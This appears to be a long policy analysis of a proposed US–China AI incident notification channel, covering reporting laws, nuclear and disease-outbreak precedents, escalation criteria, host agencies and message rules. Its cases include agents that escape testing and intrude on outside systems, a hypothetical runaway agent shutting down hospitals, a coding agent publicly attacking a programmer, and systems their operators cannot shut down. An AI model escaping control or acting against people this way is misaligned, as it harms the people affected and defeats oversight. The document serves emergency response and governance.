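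The reporting deadlines in these laws generally run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a law had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI first learned of it on 12 August. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the event instead of 83. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have heard within 69 days. Even under China's four-hour deadline, nobody would have had a duty to report the breach for the first 54 days. A reporting deadline alone does not make companies look for incidents, but a law could also require them to check within a set time what their agents did outside the test environment.

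Penalties can also delay reports. Scott Bessent, who proposed the US–China incident channel, has refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" for the Hugging Face incident and says that creators are liable for what they build. The opinion essay on AI laws welcomes this, reasonably arguing that executives who face ruin will invest in preventing such incidents. But a company that expects to be prosecuted will want its lawyers to check every sentence of a report before sending it. A government can reduce this conflict by punishing late reports severely and treating prompt ones leniently. China's measures partly do this by allowing lighter treatment for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported as required.

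### Passing a report abroad

None of these laws was written to supply information to an international warning system. The clearest provision is Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an agreement, the AI Office could share only information that isn't confidential.

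California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government, taking into account the risks to trade secrets and national security, but SB 53 does not require it to. The law does not mention foreign governments, and New York's law does not provide a route abroad either. California could therefore receive a report about an agent in a Chinese hospital on the fifteenth day and legally not pass it on. If the state did forward it, federal officials would decide whether to tell the Chinese government, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority.

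China's reporting measures do not provide for notifying other governments. A CAC official could learn of an accident within hours and still have to wait for the political leadership's permission before telling foreign counterparts.

Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to a short warning than to a full report. The company's government can tell the hospital's government that an agent has escaped and is still running without revealing how the model works or who the company's customers are. Confidentiality becomes a bigger obstacle when the hospital's government asks for evidence, because the details that make a warning believable may be the ones the company wants to protect. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.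 Companies would probably report more freely if they knew in advance what their government might pass on.

### Reporting in practice

The United States has no federal reporting law for AI companies. Their closest equivalent to a federal point of contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and is part of NIST, the American standards agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, according to the Asia Society. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot regulate the companies or stop a release.

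A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. This too is voluntary, and it focuses on what a model could do in cyber operations. Tests during this period help officials understand the model, but they don't show what the company's other agents are doing. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both happened during a company's own research or testing, so a government could evaluate every model before launch and still miss similar events.

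OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report a data breach by one of their agents, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Such a duty would burden them, but it would also bind their competitors and spare them the suspicion that they disclose only what suits them.

Chinese companies deal more closely with their regulator, because the CAC runs a compulsory security assessment of models before deployment. But the Asia Society finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Companies might therefore report an emergency quickly to an office that can't tell how serious it is.

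Outsiders can see very little of what Chinese companies know about new AI risks. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products. The review, by an American think tank, covers public reports, and Chinese firms may be telling the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a good deal in private. But American officials who receive a warning from Beijing would have fewer published cases to compare it with than Chinese officials who receive one from Washington.

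### Should domestic reporting come first?

Triolo thinks both governments would need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Medicare case supports him, because even with a perfect line to Canberra, a duty officer in Washington would have had nothing to send for 83 days unless OpenAI had chosen to tell the American government first.

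Elmgren and Koh had addressed the same point some months before he spoke. They accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility at home could cause confusion abroad, and they want more work on reporting. But they argue that waiting until reporting is fully mature "may take too long", because AI risks are growing quickly and the channel will also take time to set up.

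Australia's experience suggests that a reporting duty takes a long time to introduce, even after a widely publicised incident and with both companies saying they favour one. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but it does not expect to legislate before 2027.

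Other countries have this gap too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, found that nobody had yet implemented AI incident reporting on a wide scale. California's law has since taken effect, but there is still no equivalent federal law. Waiting for Congress to pass one could delay the US–China channel for years.

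The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates asking questions from giving warnings. A government can answer a question through a contact point without any reporting law, by telephoning its companies. In the Hugging Face sequence the victim knew first, which suggests that such questions could be an important part of the traffic. But if a government promises its rival warnings before it has a way to find out what its own companies are doing, it will break the promise without knowing it, and the rival may take its silence as a sign of guilt. There is a good case for opening the line now and promising notifications only as fast as domestic reporting can support them.

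Meetings could help in the meantime. Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments regularly exchange information about how they govern AI domestically, with industry representatives in some of the working groups. If American officials knew that Chinese laboratories had no clear duty to report accidents abroad, they would be less likely to take silence from Beijing as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

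The quickest improvement on the American side would probably be a notification clause in the agreements companies already have with CAISI. A company would call as soon as it suspected that one of its agents had entered someone else's system, and send the full account later. This would need no new law, and companies that say they want a duty to report would find it awkward to refuse. In the Medicare breach, it could have removed most of the 29-day delay between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that unless the company had also agreed to check its agents' activity more often.

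## What should trigger a notification?

The most workable trigger is probably a risk of serious harm in the other country, so that a government can send its warning before the harm occurs. States have used such triggers for nuclear accidents since 1986 and for disease outbreaks since 2007. In both fields, governments have sometimes reported late or not at all when a report would have embarrassed them. For AI, the United States and China have not published any trigger beyond the word "incident". Specialists disagree about how serious an incident must be and whether attacks and military accidents should count.

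### Too many warnings, or too late

A low threshold would send the contact point too many reports. AI agents misbehave in small ways all the time, and an official who receives 40 harmless notices a week will be slow to read the next one. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach met a similar delay in Australia.

With a high threshold, the warning comes too late to help much. In the hospital case, if the company's government can call only after patients are harmed, the hospitals lose the hours in which they could have disconnected their machines. The call is also less convincing by then.

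Suppose that a needless warning does one unit of harm, in wasted time and embarrassment, and that silence before a serious incident does 50. A government should then warn whenever the chance of a serious incident exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. At that level, roughly 49 of every 50 borderline warnings will turn out to have been needless. The receiver may start to ignore them, which makes each further false alarm more harmful. Duty officers also can't estimate a 2% chance in the middle of the night, so governments need rules based on kinds of events that an official can recognise.

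Few rules exist for when an AI incident should trigger a notification. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. That risk is a reason to set a low threshold for such cases.

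### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

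Five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state, the government must notify "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, where and when. It must then supply further details as they become available, including the likely cause and the weather that will carry the release. Each member names a contact point that other states can reach at any hour.

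Under the Convention, the duty to notify depends on where the radiation might go. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that it doesn't depend on the seven-level scale governments use to describe the severity of nuclear accidents to the public. A severe accident whose effects stay inside one country need not be reported, while a smaller one near a border may have to be. Officials therefore don't have to argue about severity in the first hours, when they know least about it.

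Compliance is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the accidents that governments hid. Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the agency's head still flew to Tokyo within a week, partly to get fuller information. The tsunami and the damaged plant were already on television, so Japan could hardly have hidden the accident.

Even a fairly clear trigger leaves the judgement to the government with most to lose from reporting, which is a bigger problem when a release is less visible. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from nuclear fuel. No government reported an accident. Scientists who pooled the measurements traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied that anything had happened there. The amounts that reached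 other countries were harmless, so whoever released the ruthenium could argue that the Convention did not apply.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, came into force in their present form in June 2007. They deal with a problem closer to that of AI, because officials often have to decide about an outbreak before they know what is causing it. When an unusual health event comes to light, officials answer four questions:

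- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. It has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so it can take three days in total and still comply. Governments must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype, without going through the questions.

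Governments don't have to establish the cause before notifying. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known origin is both serious and unusual, which makes two "yes" answers. If officials lack the information to answer the questions, they can consult the WHO confidentially.

The regulations also cover the case in which a government says nothing. The WHO may act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and when it asks a government to verify a report, the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. A US–China contact point could adopt the same rule even if the two sides agreed on nothing else, since a government can acknowledge a question about an AI agent before it knows anything about the agent.

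The record is mixed. In April 2009 the United States promptly reported two children in California with a new strain of influenza, and the WHO declared an international emergency about a week later. At the end of 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, later than the 24 hours that the regulations allow for a first reply. A delay of a day or two seems minor compared with the Soviet one in 1986, but China provided the information only after the WHO asked for it.

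South Africa's experience shows why governments hesitate to notify others. It reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, very soon after its scientists identified it, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The regulations tell states not to restrict travel more than necessary, but states that break this rule face no penalty. An AI company's home government might similarly expect other countries to restrict the company's products after a prompt warning.

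The first three questions carry over to AI fairly well. Officials could replace the fourth, on travel and trade, with one about whether the other government might mistake the incident for an attack. The hospital case would then qualify on the first, third and fourth questions before anyone had explained the agent's behaviour. A strange but harmless failure inside one laboratory would get only one "yes".

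### Testing criteria on real AI incidents

The most detailed attempt to write such a test for AI is by Gomez and colleagues, most of them from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme. They reviewed European and Californian rules for AI companies, along with incident systems from fields such as health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. They drew 27 possible criteria from these and kept eight, judging each by whether it mattered for the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be used with the information officials would realistically have.

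Officials work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes: an escalation, meaning countries should coordinate a response; an alert, to pass on information or offer help; or no action.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If no, discard it. If the evidence is weak, keep it and investigate. |
| Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes none. |
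| Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | If yes, escalate at once. |
| Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? | If yes, assess them together. |
| Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If yes, escalate. |
| Has it harmed two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if it has harmed two countries, if stopping it requires action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible. Otherwise, issue an alert if it is spreading abroad. |
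| Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | If yes, escalate. |
| Was it a near miss that would have been severe and could recur in other systems? | If yes, issue an alert. If no, discard it. |

Three events lead to immediate escalation: an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a dangerous model is stolen and nobody has confirmed that it is contained; or a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. These events resemble the four diseases that countries must always report to the WHO. In each of the three events, severe and perhaps irreversible harm is likely without action, there is little time to intervene, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage.

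Gomez and colleagues then ran ten documented incidents through the questions, and varied the details to see when the result would change. Five led to escalation:

- A group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries.
- Users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexualised images of real people, including children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour.
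- Conversations with chatbots appeared to contribute to psychological harm. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.
- Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news and video.
- A related network of websites planted propaganda where AI companies would collect it as training data.

Two of the five incidents led to alerts. One was the discovery of an exposed database holding about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents, which its owner secured within hours. In the other, a coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work. The researchers discarded the other three. An alleged ricin plot in India had no confirmed AI role. In a Canadian school shooting, ChatGPT's safety systems had flagged the attacker's conversations but had not helped to cause the attack.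 The researchers treated Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza as military and therefore out of scope.

The test worked well for sudden events with a clear AI cause and badly for harm that builds up slowly. The severity scale describes damage such as deaths and financial losses, and it does not cover distress or humiliation well. The paper scores the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3 in its table of results but at 4 to 5 in its discussion, so even its designers applied the test inconsistently. In an emergency, two governments using the same scale could easily reach different answers.

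Slow harm also has no obvious moment to send a notification. If chatbots cause some psychological harm in every country every week, the answer to the question about borders is always yes, and a constant emergency soon stops signaling anything unusual. The researchers suggest a remedy from banking, where supervisors accept a normal level of fraud and react when losses rise above it. Nobody has agreed on a normal level for AI.

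Their criticism of existing rules is more directly useful to a contact point. Most triggers in the European and Californian laws require harm to have occurred, but a developer whose model is stolen may never learn what the thieves did with it. The laws also mostly assess incidents one at a time, and some of their terms, such as the infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, are hard to check in an hour. The researchers recommend that officials decide in advance which measurable signs should trigger a notification, and rehearse with real cases.

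The researchers tried the test on ten incidents, several chosen because they were awkward, so the results can't show how often the test would fail in practice. They also judged the results themselves and did not have government officials apply the criteria under pressure.

### Proposals for the US–China channel

Elmgren and Koh's definition covers events that endanger life or property, so a government can warn others before anyone is hurt. But the event must also need a large-scale response, which excludes the Medicare breach and most of the intrusions that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

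They also propose three tiers for when the channel is used and how it works in each case. The tiers draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. In the Forum's slides for NIST, information sharing is a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, unlike a formal incident report. If the two governments applied this distinction, they could share a laboratory's near miss through a routine exchange and reserve the urgent line for an agent that is still running. That would ease the trade-off considerably, because they could disclose a minor event without treating it as an emergency.

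The experts VOA interviewed were mostly predicting what the two governments would choose. Kyle Chan expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. This threshold is easy to explain to a leader, but taken literally, it would rule out a warning about a stolen model until someone had used it. Paul Triolo suggested a much lower trigger, an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare breach would have qualified if the website had been Chinese. The great advantage of Triolo's trigger is that engineers can recognise it without estimating the harm, but it would produce far more messages as companies run more agents.

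Melanie Sisson divides incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. This division helps officials decide how to respond, since an accident calls for technical help and an attack may call for a political response. It is less useful as a trigger for notification, because the officials in the hospital case don't yet know which kind of incident they are facing.

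All these proposals would cover a runaway agent that closes hospitals, but they differ much more on real events. Gomez and colleagues escalated five incidents. Three were carried out by states or groups linked to them, and Elmgren and Koh would send these elsewhere. They would also exclude the psychological harm from chatbots, because it developed slowly, and probably the Grok images, which did not endanger life or property in the sense they seem to intend. So their channel might have carried none of the five. The two proposals have different purposes, since Gomez and colleagues' is meant for any international response and Elmgren and Koh's is for emergency warnings between two rivals. But the comparison suggests that governments could interpret "AI incident" very differently if they leave it undefined.

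### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see in four cases, each at the moment when a government has to decide whether to call. In the first, the company in the hospital case has just discovered that its agent has escaped, and the hospitals are still working normally. In the second, unknown thieves have copied the weights of a powerful model (the numbers needed to run it), but nobody has used them yet. In the third, a criminal gang has used a commercial chatbot to empty a few dozen savings accounts in both countries. In the fourth, a navy's AI-guided drone has stopped answering its operators and is drifting towards the other country's coast.

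| Case | Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Chan's threshold | Elmgren and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agent | Escalate at once | Not yet | Probably notify |
| Stolen weights | Escalate at once | Not yet | Notify, if the thieves are not a state |
| Criminal misuse | Escalate | No, the harm is too small | No, it needs no large-scale response |
| Malfunctioning drone | Escalate as written, discard as tested | Not yet | Unclear, as the channel would be civilian |

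The criteria of Gomez and colleagues lead to the right decision for the runaway agent as long as the company can't confirm that it can shut the agent down. Suppose instead that the company stops the agent after an hour, when some hospitals have postponed operations but nobody has been hurt. Officials would then move on to the later questions, and might put the harm at level 3, which is not enough to escalate. The question about borders is whether two or more countries have suffered harm, and only one has. The agent is no longer spreading and the hospitals will recover. The incident could therefore end as an alert, although a system from one country has disrupted hospitals in its rival.

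Under the criteria, the stolen weights should be escalated immediately if the model would make misuse significantly easier and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained. This seems right, because a warning before an attack gives the other government time to watch for one. But a government may not want to tell a rival that a valuable model has been stolen, because the rival's spies might look for it. It may also suspect that the rival was the thief. In its first message, the government could describe what the model can do without revealing where or how the theft happened.

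The gang's thefts show that the criteria can also be too broad. The chatbot's developer can close the gang's accounts, so it has not lost control, and the sums are small. But the thefts have harmed people in two countries, which is enough to escalate under the criteria as written, however small the harm. Applied literally, this rule would send the contact point a large share of the world's online fraud. A sensible official would pass the case to the police. If the same gang had obtained expert help with a nerve agent, the criteria would rightly require an immediate warning.

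Governments could fix both weaknesses by requiring notification whenever an incident has caused, or could cause, serious harm in the other country. This rule would cover the agent that disrupted foreign hospitals but not the emptied savings accounts. It is close to the trigger in the nuclear Convention, with "serious" added because small AI harms cross borders far more often than radiation does. The two sides would still have to agree on what "serious" means, ideally by listing examples such as hospitals, power grids and payment systems.

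### Military accidents

The drone is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Its operators can't control it and the criteria table doesn't exclude any field, so the criteria should lead to immediate escalation. But *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) puts military use outside the framework's scope. The researchers discarded the Israeli targeting systems as military, although they had estimated that case to be the most severe of the ten.

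There are good reasons to leave military accidents out. Armed forces won't explain a weapon's software to a rival, and a civilian official on duty would know little about it. The United States and China already have military links, and a civilian channel that carried reports of military accidents might become as vulnerable to political disputes as those links are.

The case for including military systems is that a malfunctioning weapon is the accident most likely to look like an attack. The line between military and civilian systems is also blurred. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship, for example, would be hard to classify as either a military incident or the failure of a commercial product.

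Nuclear diplomacy offers a compromise. The 1986 Convention invites states to report accidents with nuclear weapons without obliging them to, and all five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they would. The United States and the Soviet Union had already bound themselves in 1971 to notify each other of some of these accidents.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a "refer out" route, which would pass serious military cases to another body instead of discarding them. In the drone case, the civilian contact would accept the message, confirm receipt and pass it to the military link, so an officer unsure which line to use could use either. Under Sisson's version of the same rule, an incident in nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

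### Attacks by states

Elmgren and Koh would leave out attacks already attributed to a state. This makes the channel easier for Beijing and Washington to accept, since their officials would not want to answer for their spies through an office set up for safety.

Gomez and colleagues considered making intent one of their criteria but rejected it, because officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours and governments need to coordinate whatever the intent. They cite the health regulations, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A doctor who sees a case of smallpox, for example, has to report it before anyone investigates where it came from.

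These positions conflict less than they seem to. Governments could decide whether to notify each other based on an incident's effects, and hand the case to diplomats once one government formally blames the other. A government could then avoid awkward questions by declaring an incident political. To limit the damage, the two sides could agree to continue technical help after an accusation, since the hospitals need the list of infected machines regardless of who sent the agent.

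Asking questions through the channel would also signal that the victim's government has not yet decided to treat the incident as an attack. If the government went straight to the ambassador instead, the other side would guess that an accusation was coming.

### Voluntary or binding notice

Elmgren and Koh want notice to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like regulation. A voluntary channel is much quicker to agree on, and neither side has to fear that the other will use a missed deadline against it. It also suits governments that can't yet see what their own companies are doing.

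Binding notice has precedents in the nuclear and health systems, but neither has a real penalty for failing to notify, and governments have delayed despite the duty. A duty still helps because it lets other states say that a government has broken a rule, which they could not do when the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl in 1986. It also protects officials. A Chinese duty officer takes a personal risk if he calls Washington on his own initiative, but an agreement that requires the notice would make sending it part of his job.

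Voluntary promises to share information are weakest when the information is embarrassing. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation in August 2019, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting each have limits when a system relies on only one of them, which suggests combining them. The paper covers domestic reporting by companies and the public, where a regulator can punish a company, so the lesson applies only loosely to two governments that can't punish each other in the same way.

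The US–China channel could reasonably start by requiring each government to acknowledge the other's questions. Warnings could be voluntary at first, except perhaps for a very short list of events both sides already agree on, such as an agent active in the other country that its developer can't shut down. The two governments could extend the list as their domestic reporting improves, and the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would be a natural place to do it.

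Each government needs someone who can write that list. The Asia Society argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Neither country clearly has such an agency yet. Until they do, whichever officials hear the news first will have to decide whether to call, with only a one-word trigger to guide them.

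## Who should answer, and what should the message say?

In the United States, the State Department's risk reduction centre is probably the best office to receive an AI warning, as long as it can quickly reach people who understand AI models and cyber intrusions. In China, the strongest candidate is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), working with the foreign ministry. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly named its office. The first message can be short, and a duty officer should be able to send it without asking permission.

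### The possible hosts

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Few officials know how to test advanced models and also have the authority to make decisions. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the people in China best placed to deal with Americans often hold little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners.

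The table compares eight possible hosts. The last column is a judgement based mainly on past crises.

| Possible host | Technical skill | Authority | Round-the-clock staff | Risk of political suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Little on AI | Speaks for the government abroad but can't give orders to companies | Yes, at its risk reduction centre | Moderate |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The strongest in government on advanced models | None over companies | None known | Moderate |
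| US Treasury | Little on AI | High, through Scott Bessent's access to Trump | None known for AI | High, because it leads the trade talks |
| US military | Strong on weapons and cyber operations | Commands its own systems but not companies | Yes | High |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Little, so it relies on outside experts | Speaks abroad but can't direct other ministries | Uncertain | Moderate to high |
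| CAC, with its response team CNCERT | Strong on networks, growing on AI | Regulates AI companies and has a short route to Xi | Probably, through CNCERT | Untested |
| Chinese technical institutes | Strong on testing models | None | None known | Low, though US sanctions affect some |
| Chinese military | Strong on its own systems | Commands its own systems | Yes, but staff can't speak freely | High |

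CAISI knows American models and their developers better than any other U.S. agency, but its position is weak. The Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations temporarily. CAISI also assesses Chinese companies' models, so Beijing might hesitate to tell it about a Chinese failure.

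*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent was able to put the alert proposal to Chinese officials in September because he already led the trade talks, and that he kept chip export controls out of it. But AI is not the Treasury's traditional field, and Bessent's small AI staff must already coordinate with many other agencies. The Treasury can lead the dialogue without answering the emergency line, and it is probably better to separate the two jobs so that a tariff dispute is less likely to affect the line.

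The State Department can speak for the government and already has a staffed watch center. But it lacks AI specialists, and the Geneva channel it helped lead in 2024 did not continue after the change of administration. The Asia Society says the main reason was that generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the channel and no technical institution had a stake in it.

Whichever host Washington picks, it should give Beijing the name of an office rather than a person, because officials change. Since Burns's removal, Trump has also replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, KJZZ reported in November.

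China's foreign ministry has put its arms control department in charge of coordinating AI policy. Sheehan considers this an improvement on the 2024 talks, when the department for North America led the delegation. But the ministry can't direct the agencies that regulate AI, and it may see an AI channel mainly as part of the wider relationship. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 talks much as it had treated the climate dialogues, as a pillar of stable relations. That comparison is worrying because China suspended its climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

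The CAC writes and enforces most of China's binding AI rules. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission now chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, so its warnings can reach Xi quickly. It takes the danger seriously, and in September it warned publicly about extreme risks from loss of control, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Its main weakness is that it has little experience abroad. For most of the past five years it has focused on keeping AI within China's political controls on online content, and Sheehan does not think it has dealt much with foreign officials on technical matters.

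The technical institutes would be useful advisers because they can interpret evidence such as a strange log file, but they can't order a company to switch anything off. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, recommends CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Lab for talks on testing models. It considers Peng Cheng Lab less suitable because of its close links to the military. The United States has since put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

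### The proposed pairing

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI deal with China's foreign ministry and the CAC. In each country, the diplomatic body would handle relations with the other government and the technical one would supply the facts. Elmgren and Koh model the management of the American centre on that of the nuclear centre, whose director is a State Department official and whose deputy is a senior active-duty officer, traditionally from the Air Force. An AI centre could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

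Elmgren and Koh favour civilian hosts partly because they expect political disputes to disrupt military links more easily. The other reason is that AI companies already deal with CAISI and the CAC, so a warning could go straight to people who understand it. They hope that the CAC could pass notifications to its specialists without first sending them up the political chain. That seems optimistic for an organisation so close to the party leadership, although they recommend that it take part as a state agency rather than in its other identity, as a party body.

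The pairing is incomplete because CAISI tests models, and the hospital case is also a break-in that requires people to trace traffic and clean infected machines. Those people work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and at CNCERT in China. If an agent were helping someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, the American experts to call would be at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. The State Department's duty officer therefore needs a list of specialists, sorted by type of incident.

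There is also a good argument for Elmgren and Koh's alternative in emergencies, in which the CAC leads on the Chinese side. The foreign ministry would have to ask the CAC for the facts anyway, and each extra office adds delay. But Washington can't choose which Chinese agency hosts the contact point, and the two countries' host agencies don't need to match, as long as each knows what kind of specialist is at the other end.

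### A linked military route

A purely civilian channel would be poorly suited to handling a drone that stops following its operators' commands. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels, including the maritime talks and the Defense Telephone Link, to deal with military AI "in the physical world". Ruhl suggests that the two governments either use one AI hotline for both civilian and military systems or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines.

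According to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, governments that respond to a crisis with AI-enabled military platforms create more opportunities for a platform to fail, or for someone to use one in a way that escalates the crisis. Suppose the hospital's government sends AI-guided patrol boats to sea as a precaution and one strays. The civilian contacts would already be busy with the hospitals, and neither could say what the boat's orders were.

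Separate but linked civilian and military routes seem better than a single hotline, which would expose civilian warnings to the disputes that have stopped communication on the military link. Each civilian office could include a military liaison, as the American nuclear centre does with its Air Force deputy, and both routes could use the same case numbers. If the presidents' unwritten understanding on military AI holds, the liaison should be able to find someone who knows what the AI system involved was supposed to do. But Bessent's remarks in a Reuters report suggest that the understanding may cover only major military actions, which may not include an incident with a stray patrol boat.

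### Facts, meaning and decisions

The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one or two years, in which expert bodies communicate through technical channels while diplomatic and security institutions provide political oversight. An emergency channel could work similarly.

In the hospital case, technical staff would exchange facts such as addresses, times and what the agent does to a machine, without discussing blame. Diplomats would deal with what the incident means. Someone senior has to tell the other side that no part of the government ordered the intrusion, because a duty officer can't honestly vouch for every intelligence service and military unit. A diplomat would have to ask them first, which takes time, and one of them may still keep an operation secret.

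The two conversations should run at the same time. If every technical question had to go through ministers in both capitals, the agent would keep spreading while officials waited for answers. Elmgren and Koh's ban on discussing attribution makes more sense then, because the hospital's government can raise that issue through diplomats while the engineers keep working.

Leaders would join only under conditions that both sides had agreed beforehand, such as these:

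- People have died, or the harm is still spreading and nobody has stopped it within a few hours.
- The system has entered a network that controls nuclear weapons or other major military forces.
- Either government is preparing to retaliate.
- The other side has not acknowledged an urgent message within an hour.

A government would not tell its rival that it was preparing to retaliate, so that condition would work as an instruction to its own officials, who would have to show their leader the other side's explanation before the leader ordered retaliation. The last condition guards against a contact that has failed or that a ministry has told to keep quiet. It is also the easiest to apply, because it depends only on how much time has passed.

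### Who may send the first message

The most useful rule would give the duty officer standing permission to acknowledge a message, ask whether a system belongs to the other side, and send a first notice of facts. The officer would tell superiors at the same time. Anything that assigns blame, apologises, offers compensation or describes the government's intentions would wait for a senior official.

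Leaders may worry that a junior official will embarrass them. They can limit that risk by approving the form in advance, so that the officer only fills in the blanks. The officer might also need the company or the national response team to confirm that the system is outside its operators' control and that it has probably reached, or could soon reach, machines in the other country.

This would be a large change for Beijing, whose staff on the defence link have had to check with their leaders before discussing anything sensitive. As a compromise that still limits the delay, superiors could have, say, 30 minutes to object before the officer sends the notice. But a Chinese official might not trust the rule unless it came from very high up, perhaps the commission that Cai Qi chairs.

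Officers will sometimes send a notice that turns out to be wrong. Correcting it an hour later is somewhat embarrassing, and both governments should agree not to treat a corrected notice as evidence of bad faith. If an officer loses a promotion over the first mistaken notice, the next officer will wait until they are certain before sending one.

### An exchange in the hospital case

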